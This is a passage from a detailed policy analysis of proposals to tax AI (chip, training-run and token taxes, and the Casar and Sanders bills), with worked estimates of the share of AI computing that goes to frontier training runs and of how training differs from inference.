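| Lautz and colleagues | Receipts tax, slower deductions | Land, energy and jobs | A neutral tax on profits |
| Reason Foundation | Compute tax | Job losses, public finances | Waiting, then perhaps consumption or profit taxes |

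None of these would do much to change how developers train frontier models. Gordon and Patel mention global security among lawmakers' worries but do not discuss it further. Albrecht comes closest to discussing the danger but dismisses it in a sentence, arguing that once people can claim any external effect they like, the debate becomes a mess of assertions that AI is wonderful or is going to kill everyone. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know the right rate, but it does not justify a rate of zero, which also rests on a guess about the harm.

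Some critics would stop subsidising AI, which could slow it slightly. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, Michel (2026) of Cato proposes letting the Section 48D tax credit expire on schedule, as the easiest way for Congress to stop supporting data-centre construction. Scott Lincicome, also at Cato, would end all the subsidies and predicts that companies would build the data centres anyway, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. If Lincicome is right, ending the subsidies would save public money and have little effect on frontier training.

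## The case for taxing training runs or model output instead of chips

A third option is to leave chips untaxed and tax what people do with them. This would answer the complaint that a chip tax treats summarizing a hospital's records like a frontier training run. But supporters disagree about which activity to tax. Those who fear dangerous models would tax only training, because they think the harm comes from making a more capable model. Others want money for public budgets or displaced workers, and they would tax only what models produce, since a model brings in revenue only when somebody uses it.

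### Opposite burdens

In this illustrative example, a developer uses 10 million chip-hours for a training run, hospitals buy record summaries that take another 10 million, and households buy chatbot use that takes another 10 million. Computing costs $2.50 per chip-hour, and sellers charge customers only that. The chip tax adds 33 cents per chip-hour, as before. The training-run tax is 60 cents per chip-hour, the invented external cost of training used earlier, and the token tax is 10 per cent of the customer's bill.

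| Tax | Training run | Hospitals | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tax | $3.3 million | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Training-run tax | $6 million | $0 | $0 |
| Token tax on all sales | $0 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Token tax on households only | $0 | $0 | $2.5 million |

Once prices adjust, each tax also affects the activity it doesn't charge directly, because a developer eventually has to recover its training costs from customers and a token tax reduces the sales that pay for training. The two taxes still affect different decisions. A training-run tax makes the next large run less attractive without discouraging use of the finished model, because it is a one-off cost that doesn't increase with each question answered. A token tax raises the cost of every answer sold, but a developer that trains for a year without selling any output owes no tax.

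A government that chose the wrong tax could miss its goal. Taxing tokens to reduce dangerous training runs would charge users such as hospitals, while a well-funded developer could train as before. If the government wanted steady revenue, a tax on training runs would leave it dependent on a handful of companies that could move their runs abroad.

### Matching the tax to the harm

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax close to the customer works best when harm grows with use, and when customers respond to price and have less harmful alternatives. Their example is electricity demand. A tax further up the supply chain works better, they say, when the harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, as with unrestricted access to frontier models without safeguards.

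Under this rule, someone who fears the creation of a more capable model should tax training. But Faivre and Cen's own example concerns a model's availability, which depends on both the training run and the decision to release the model. A developer that trains a model and keeps it private would owe the same training-run tax as one that publishes the weights.

A tax on output is not always the best choice for redistribution. Faivre and Cen discuss artists and writers whose work developers use for training without paying them. A tax on the amount of human-made training data, with relief for developers that pay creators, would encourage developers to change how they obtain data. A tax on profits from AI products could raise money for the creators but would give developers little reason to change.

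Faivre and Cen also want AI taxes to pay for government oversight, which would take much less money than replacing income tax. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates advanced AI models, could receive up to $10 million in the 2026 financial year. A tax of 60 cents per chip-hour on one training run of 17 million chip-hours would cover that.

### Counting the operations in a training run

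A training-run tax would charge for the arithmetic operations used to train a model, probably above a threshold that spares universities and small firms. The developer would report the total, which an auditor could check in two ways. The first uses the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. For an illustrative model with 200 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (the figure Faivre and Cen give for Meta's Llama 3), the total is

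6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The second method uses the data centre's records of chip-hours. If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, it completes 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the run needs 12.5 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 52 days. If the records showed twice as many chip-hours, the auditor would have reason to ask what else the developer had trained.

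A rate of 60 cents per chip-hour is about $4.2 million per 10²⁵ operations. If the tax applied only to operations above a threshold of 10²⁵, this developer would pay $3.3 million, or about 11 per cent of the $31 million cost of renting the chips. If crossing the threshold made the whole run taxable, the bill would be $7.5 million, and developers would have a strong reason to stop just below the threshold. Under either rule, a developer could try to split one run into several smaller ones, so the law would have to add together all the training behind a model, which requires a workable definition of training.

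A fixed threshold would also exempt more capable models as training methods improve. If the developer found a way to train an equally capable model with half the operations, the total would fall to 0.9 × 10²⁵ and the tax to zero. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold to keep taxing equally capable models. The tax would also miss failed experiments and small test runs, even though they help developers build better models. Calero's tax on all research and development computing would include them, but mislabelled research could escape it.

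A developer could avoid a tax on training runs, as with a chip tax, by training abroad and then selling the model at home. A government could respond by charging the tax when the developer first sells access to the model in the country, based on all the operations used to train it, wherever they took place. This would remove the tax advantage of training abroad for models that the developer sells in the country, but not for models that it keeps for internal use.

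Another way to charge for training is a deposit, which Bornstein and Bedi suggest a developer pay beforehand in proportion to the energy the training will use. The developer would get part of it back if the training or the finished model proves efficient. In a second version, the government returns the deposit with interest after a set period if the model has caused no safety problems. Unlike a tax on operations, the second version leaves a careful developer paying less than a careless one. It suits moderate harms that appear quickly. A deposit large enough to matter in a catastrophe would be more than any company could pay, and some harms would appear only after the government had returned the money. Bornstein and Bedi mainly want to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete, and the permit-trading system they develop in detail covers running models.

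### Why Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first

The best-developed economic case for taxing output comes from Korinek and Lockwood, who want to know how governments can raise money if AI replaces most human work. Taxes on wages would then bring in less and less. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of everything the economy produces, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

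where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay. With ε at 0.5, the ceiling is 46 per cent of output when capital receives 40 per cent of income, and less than 10 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, labour loses importance but people still account for nearly all consumption, so the government can tax their spending. A constant consumption tax takes the same share of spending now or later, so it leaves the reward for saving unchanged. They show that a 25 per cent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. A tax on computing equipment reduces the reward for saving, so they prefer token taxes on final consumers in the first stage and reserve compute taxes mainly for the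 second.

In the second stage, autonomous AI systems own much of the capital, so a tax on human consumption no longer reaches most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the capital directly to harvesting from a growing tree. In their simplest version, an AI system owns all the capital, the government takes a fraction τ of it each year, and people live on the proceeds. A higher τ gives people more to consume this year but leaves less capital to grow. If people value next year's wellbeing at β times this year's, the best rate maximises

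ln τ + (β / (1 − β)) × ln(1 − τ).

The first term is the gain from taking a larger share, and the second is the loss from slower growth, added up over all later years. The two balance at τ = 1 − β, which gives the 4 per cent a year mentioned earlier when β is 0.96. The best rate depends on how willing people are to accept uneven consumption. If they are less willing to wait for a larger payoff, and the capital grows by 20 per cent a year before tax, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent.

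Korinek and Lockwood's timetable makes sense for revenue, their only subject, but it is too late for anyone who wants to prevent dangerous AI. The tax on computing becomes important only once autonomous systems control much of the economy, which is close to the outcome that many supporters of a training tax want to avoid. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, a frontier developer that would benefit from the paper's advice to exempt AI development. According to the paper's disclosure, Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

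### Billing and auditing tokens

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) turns this advice into a tax that a government could collect. The AI company would add a percentage to the customer's bill for tokens and pass it to the government where the customer lives. Business customers would be exempt, as would AI companies with revenue below some threshold. Because the tax follows the customer, a company could not avoid it by moving its data centre, and countries without AI companies would also collect revenue.

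The company might report fewer tokens than it sold, so Irwin and colleagues propose an audit in three stages, carried out largely by the cloud provider that runs the model:

1. The provider compares the company's reported tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the government charges for the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses, with separate averages for different languages.
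3. If that fails too, outside auditors examine how the model generates its output.

Each stage has to account for ways of hiding use. Software can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way, a company can secretly substitute a cheaper model, and reasoning models produce many tokens that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so a token tax introduced now would need the third, which companies would resist to protect their trade secrets. They still rate the tax's auditability as high in their comparison with other taxes, which seems premature.

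Much of this counting is unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of sales, because invoices already show what customers paid. Token counts matter more when the price barely reflects use, as with a free chatbot or a flat monthly subscription. They would also be needed for companies that run open models on their own machines and buy no tokens. Irwin and colleagues would use registries of advanced GPUs to find these companies. A token tax that covered them would therefore require tracking chips long after a chip tax would have been paid.

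The U.S. House's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which would fund jobs from a tax on AI, deals with the problem of token counts differently. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 6 August. Large AI companies would pay tax on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever tax is higher. In a *New York Times* interview reposted as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar said this would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

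The rates start at 2 per cent of the tokens' market value and 3 per cent of revenue, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill tracker PRIA. They rise when unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, exceeds 5 per cent. At the starting rates, the token calculation produces the higher tax only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what customers paid. For most sales, then, the "token tax" would be a 3 per cent tax on revenue, with the token calculation as a safeguard for when services are free or heavily discounted.

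Casar's aim also leads him to target different customers. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses to avoid distorting production. Casar wants to discourage businesses from replacing workers, and in his May article *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) he argued for a higher tax rate on AI used by big corporations than on AI used by individuals. He described slower adoption as "a feature as much as a bug". According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. The tax office would therefore have to decide why a company had adopted a model.

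In the same May article, Casar proposed measuring both tokens and the computing used to train and run models, again to prevent gaming. The bill uses revenue instead of computing as the second measure. A tax on revenue does not charge a developer for training until the model earns money.

### Operations as an alternative to tokens

Irwin and colleagues call a tax on computing operations one of the most serious alternatives to their own proposal, and accept that it may be easier to audit. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI already set thresholds in training operations, as a rough measure of a model's capability and risk.

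They still prefer tokens, partly because they consider operations an unstable measure of the work that AI replaces. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and a later improvement halves the operations needed. A tax on operations would fall by half and the token tax would stay the same, although the code replaces as much human work as before. That holds for a fixed charge per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the bill, so their tax would also fall by half if the company passed on its savings by halving the price.

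The example also shows that the right design depends on the tax's aim. A tax that falls when a model needs fewer operations is appropriate if the harm is electricity use, but defective if the harm is lost work. For frontier risk, the relevant operations are those used in training, and few of them appear in any customer's token count. Irwin and colleagues would welcome a combination of the two taxes, but they designed theirs to address unemployment and lost tax revenue. They argue that these economic risks have received too little attention compared with the dangers of capable models.

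### Senate bill 4825

One U.S. Senate bill uses a threshold based on training operations, although it does not tax them. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would impose an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", which each company would pay by issuing enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, halving each existing owner's stake.

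The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI businesses, which include AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. Only the definition of AI services uses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It covers developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least that much computation. The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year as training methods improved. The definitions of data centres and infrastructure cover both developing and operating models, so a company could fall under the tax through training, inference or selling chips.

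Once a company is covered, neither training nor inference changes the rate. A developer that trains ten frontier models gives up the same half of its shares as one that trains a single model, and answering a billion more questions doesn't increase that share. A company with $150 million in receipts could train a model far above 10²⁵ operations and owe no tax. The bill could still reduce investment in both uses, since private owners would keep only half of any future profits. It would also make it more expensive to raise money for a training run, because a company that issued 10 million new shares to investors would have to issue another 10 million to the government.

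The main purpose of Sanders's bill is redistribution. His office expects the fund to hold $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would allow Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, which would be $350 billion before costs, or roughly $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

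The bill's most direct effect on dangerous training would come through ownership. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and place representatives on each company's board. These representatives would have to promote public safety, along with worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill protects them from legal challenge if doing so conflicts with the company's financial interests. They could therefore oppose a particular training run without raising the price of inference. With half the shares, the commission could block a shareholder proposal but would need other owners' support to pass one.

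## How much AI computing goes to training frontier models

Final training runs, which produce the models that frontier developers release, probably use about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing. A uniform chip tax would therefore fall almost entirely on other work. The share is closer to 30 per cent if it includes all the computing used to build better models, such as experiments and models that are never released. Both figures are rough because they come from multiplying separate estimates: the leading labs' share of the world's computing, the share of that used for research and development, and the share of research and development used for final training runs.

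### The leading labs' share of the world's chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, measures computing in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

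Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips were still in storage or waiting for installation. About 16 million were running if chips typically go into use three months after sale, or 12 million if the lag is six months.

Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so their shares have to be inferred from other evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives these estimates for the five American labs with the most computing at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

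| Lab | Central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure for data-centre power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
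| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company statements about its Memphis sites |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported of the large ones. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power draw of the chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the going rental prices gives almost the same number, 1.64 million chips. The Anthropic figure rests on a competitor's estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them.

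The shares of computing used by the AI labs at Google and Meta are hard to estimate because their parent companies also use AI chips for many other things. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing serves its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Meta uses chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Epoch AI assigns each lab roughly half of its parent's computing and calls its own split for Meta "vibe-sy".

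The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation. Assuming the longer installation lag lowers the figures for the world, Google and Meta, and raises the five labs' share to about 47 per cent. This agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion in May that the labs probably had less than half.

A chip tax applies only to new chips, so the labs' share of additions matters more than their share of the stock. Epoch AI's estimates for the five labs at the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million, so the labs gained roughly 4.7 million during 2025. If the world's operating stock tripled to 16 million over the same year, it grew by 10.7 million, and the labs took 44 per cent of the increase. The calculation below uses 45 per cent.

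Epoch AI does not fully break down who uses the rest of the computing, but it lists smaller developers of language models and companies that run open-weight models among the likely users. Others use AI chips for recommendation systems, images and sound, biology or robotics. Some of this computing is also used for training, but little of it trains frontier models.

Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the tax would reach these two labs through their rent. A chip's user can also change after its owner has paid the tax. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had used for its own models. It is a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

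### Research and customers inside the labs

Few developers publish how they divide their computing between research and customers. The available figures measure spending:

| Developer and period | Research and development | Inference for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | about 70% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
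| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The research figure for OpenAI in 2024 comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Subtracting it from OpenAI's cloud bill of $6.8 billion that year leaves a little under $2 billion for inference. The figures for the other developers are from Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026. They had few paying customers, with revenues of $53 million and $27 million in the periods shown, which partly explains why research took so much of their computing.

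The figures in the Anthropic row are based on press reports of $4.1 billion in training costs and a 40 per cent gross margin on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI treats the other 60 per cent of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026 provides firmer and more recent evidence. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). By that estimate, Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on computing for customers, who brought in $16.3 billion of revenue.

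Two-thirds is a reasonable round figure for the research share, though it is too high for OpenAI, whose share in 2025 was 50 per cent. The 50 per cent excludes the inference that Microsoft runs when it sells access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks this inference could need up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's whole fleet, and including that much would cut OpenAI's research share to 40 per cent. Anthropic's accounts already include the equivalent inference on other companies' clouds, because Anthropic pays for it.

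"Research and development" includes both training and the inference that developers use in their research. Some of that inference generates practice answers during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its own output.

### Final training runs

Before a developer begins the run that produces a named model, it tests ideas at smaller scales, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu wanted to know how much of the research budget was left for the final run. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research spending from the listing documents, then estimated how many arithmetic operations went into each model released in a period starting one quarter later. They converted the operations into dollars with the formula

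cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for most training and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing most values from those ranges.

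Final training runs made up 12.3 per cent of research and development computing at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Epoch AI earlier estimated the share at OpenAI in 2024 at 9.6 per cent, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

The MiniMax result depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. It accounts for about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training cost, but that cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 per cent. This is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove the experiments behind them.

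There is also reason to expect a lower share at the frontier, because a developer that is behind can learn from others which methods work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to be sure, but OpenAI, the only frontier lab among them, has the lowest share, so one-tenth seems a fair assumption for the five leading labs. If the pattern holds, a tax on final runs alone would take a larger part of a follower's research budget than of a leader's.

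These are shares of spending, not of operations performed. Experiments lose more chip time than final runs do to failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably perform more than a tenth of the operations. Spending is the better measure for a chip tax because the tax also applies to wasted chip time.

### Multiplying the shares

With 45 per cent of new computing going to the five labs, two-thirds of that to research and development, and one-tenth of research and development to final runs, the share for final training runs is

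0.45 × 2/3 × 1/10 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

The next table applies these shares to the $8,000 tax from the earlier example, averaged over all chips.

| Use | Share of computing | Part of the $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs at the five labs | 3% | $240 |
| Their other research and development | 27% | $2,160 |
| Their inference for customers | 15% | $1,200 |
| All other users | 55% | $4,400 |

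The share of AI computing that goes to final training runs varies a good deal with the assumptions. If the labs have 38 per cent of the computing, spend half of it on research and put 9.6 per cent of that half into final runs, the share is 1.8 per cent. With 47 per cent for the labs and MiniMax's figures for the other two steps, it is 8.4 per cent. Even at the higher figure, more than nine-tenths of the tax would fall on other uses.

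An American tax would have a somewhat different base from a worldwide one. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Final runs would make up at most about 4 per cent of the American tax base, and all the five labs' research and development at most about 42 per cent. These upper limits assume that every chip the labs use is in the United States.

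The shares are also only approximate if the tax is a percentage of the chip's price, because H100-equivalents measure speed. Google's own chips cost less than Nvidia's for the same speed, so Google would pay less tax than its share of computing suggests.

The 3 per cent figure supports the complaint that a chip tax falls mostly on uses other than frontier training only if the danger comes from final runs alone. For anyone who thinks the experiments are what make the next model more capable, the relevant figure is 30 per cent. A tax on final runs would miss nine-tenths of this research computing. A chip tax would reach all of it, but about 70 cents of every dollar collected would come from other uses.

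### A check against Anthropic's models

A separate piece of evidence suggests that one-tenth is not far too low for final runs, and may be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Denain and Wu's formula turns this ceiling into dollars. They assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

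10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 112 million chip-hours.

At $2.25 an hour, that costs about $250 million. The ends of Denain and Wu's ranges give $120 million and $560 million.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). One run at the ceiling would therefore cost between 1 and 6 per cent of that quarter's bill. Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion over the first nine months of the year. If two-thirds of that went to research and development, a tenth of the research budget was about $1.26 billion, enough for five runs at the ceiling. Most of the models were below the ceiling, so Anthropic would have needed to train more than five of them, or a few much larger ones, to spend that much.

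The conversion could overstate or understate the cost. Denain and Wu chose their utilisation figures for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, and Anthropic's equipment may achieve higher utilisation. But reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than other training. If half of the operations came from reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the cost of the run would rise from $250 million to about $440 million. Prices are uncertain too. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing came under short-term commitments, which the company says cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts.

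Kaplan's statement also implies that if the training-run tax began at 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic would have owed nothing on most of its 2026 models, including some that Kaplan counts as advances at the frontier.

### Whether inference is taking a growing share

If developers are moving their chips from research to customers, the share used for training will shrink and the case against a uniform tax will strengthen. The evidence from the labs is mixed. At OpenAI, inference rose from about 30 per cent of computing spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. At Anthropic, it fell from 40 per cent in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, even though revenue grew sharply. Part of that fall may come from comparing press reports with a company filing, but Anthropic's figures show no shift from research to customers.

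Figures on the growth of inference capacity don't show how much computing goes to training either. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, so each unit of arithmetic capacity came to support about 1.8 times as much inference. Such gains are possible partly because a chip producing text has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so faster memory can speed up inference even when arithmetic is no faster. A developer that kept half of its chips on inference throughout the year would also have seen its inference capacity grow much faster than its arithmetic capacity. Half of its tax bill would still have fallen on inference, though spread over many more answers.

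Demand for inference is rising. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That gives developers a reason to move chips to serving customers. But unmet demand uses no computing, and a shortage can also lead to higher prices. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had already risen by about 30 per cent in 2026.

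People often say that inference takes two-thirds of AI computing. This may be true of the world as a whole even though the leading labs spend about two-thirds of theirs on research. In the calculation above, the labs' inference is 15 per cent of the world's computing and other users have 55 per cent. Suppose those other users spend a tenth of their computing on research and training, and the rest on running models. Inference then takes

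15% + (0.9 × 55%) = 64.5%

of the total, or almost two-thirds. The labs develop models that others run many times over, and a company that sorts social-media posts or hosts an open-weight model has much less need for research of its own. The one-tenth for other users is invented, however. If they spent 30 per cent of their computing on research and training, inference would take only 53.5 per cent of the world total.

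The labs' share of the world's chips could matter more to the tax than how the labs divide those chips among uses. The computing power of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), but the computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), and each dollar buys more computing as chips improve.

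Epoch AI gives a simple illustration, rather than a forecast, in which the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's computing and quadruple their amount every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. This could not continue for long, because the companies would run out of other users' chips to take over. For their computing to keep quadrupling after that, world spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year, from a level already near $1 trillion.

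If the leading labs did reach 80 per cent and divided their computing as they do now, final training runs would still make up only about 5 per cent of the tax base. All frontier research and development would make up about 53 per cent, compared with 30 per cent today, so a uniform chip tax would fall mainly on developing frontier models.

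## Whether training can be told apart from inference

A tax on training, or an exemption for inference, needs a test that separates the two. Only training runs a backward pass and changes the model's weights, and a probe on a chip's power cable can distinguish them with about 97 per cent accuracy. But developers now use a lot of inference to train models, and in some training runs most of the chips never perform a backward pass. A tax that relied on the physical difference would miss that work.

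### The backward pass

By the rule of thumb from earlier, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, while inference takes only the two in the forward pass. The backward pass takes twice as many operations because the chip makes two calculations at each layer, or stage, of the network, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The chip calculates how a change in the layer's weights would alter the error, so that training can adjust them, and how a change in the layer's input would alter the error, which it needs for the previous layer's calculations. *BREAD* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, uses the same split.

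Beam, an open-weight model from the developer Reflection, can serve as an example. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 501.3 billion weights, but each token passes through only 23.4 billion of them, and the smaller number determines the arithmetic. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.34 × 10¹⁰) × (2.38 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

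Answering users takes about 47 billion operations per token. The finished model would use as many operations as pretraining did once it had processed 71 trillion tokens, three times the number in its pretraining text. An auditor who knew only the total number of operations could not tell whether they had been used for pretraining or for answering users.

### Generation inside reinforcement learning

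In reinforcement learning, one set of chips runs inference to generate a model's attempts at each problem, several per problem. A program or another model scores the attempts. Other chips then run forward and backward passes over them and adjust the model's weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The new weights go back to the first set of chips, and the cycle repeats.

The share of the arithmetic that goes to generation depends on how many tokens the model processes while generating for each token it learns from. If that ratio is r, generation takes 2r operations per weight and learning takes 6, so the share is

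2r ÷ (2r + 6) = r ÷ (r + 3).

When r, the number of tokens generated for each token learned from, is 1, generation takes a quarter of the total operations. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of how to train AI agents more efficiently, attributes 89 per cent of the operations in a run with a model of 8.19 billion weights to generation and 11 per cent to learning. That implies an r of about 24. For every token the model learned from, the run used roughly 400 billion operations on generation and 49 billion on learning.

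The ratio is high partly because the training method drops any problem whose attempts all get the same score, since comparing them teaches the model nothing. The count for generation also includes text that the model reads, which can grow quickly when an agent rereads a long record of its earlier steps.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a simpler count, in which generation is a much lower share of the computation. In this count, the model learns from every token it generates, and an unchanged copy of the model reads each token once as a reference. For each token, generation takes 2 operations per weight, the reference copy takes 2, and learning takes 6, so generation is a fifth of the total.

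A chip tax depends on chip time, though, and generation takes a larger share of chip time than of operations. In *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala says that a GPU runs at about 10 per cent of its peak speed when it generates text and 30 to 50 per cent in training. Suppose generation is a fifth of the operations and runs at 10 per cent of peak speed, while the rest runs at 40 per cent. Both parts then take the same time, so generation accounts for half of the chip time.

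Generating answers takes a large share of reinforcement learning in every measurement here, but the share varies with the length of the answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured it at 49 per cent of the time in one set of tests, and 58 per cent when the model reasoned at greater length. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70 per cent of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95 per cent of the time when the limit was 32,000 tokens or higher.

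Some developers use separate chips for the generation and learning parts of reinforcement learning, which makes the division easy to see. Reflection ran Beam's reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At full size, the system had 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for learning, so 82 per cent of the chips ran no backward pass. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists 16 chips for generation and 8 for learning in a much smaller run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, says that reinforcement learning on the larger model used about 5 times as much GPU capacity for inference as for training, and that the smaller model used 14 times as much.

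For a tax on training runs, whether it covers generation can matter more than the rate. If Beam's system had run at full size for all four weeks, it would have used 7.1 million chip-hours. At the invented rate of 60 cents per chip-hour used earlier, the tax would be $4.2 million if it covered the whole system and less than $0.8 million if it covered only the chips that changed the weights. Pretraining took at most 4.1 million chip-hours, on 6,144 chips. By this estimate, about half of the chip time in Beam's two largest training stages went to generation.

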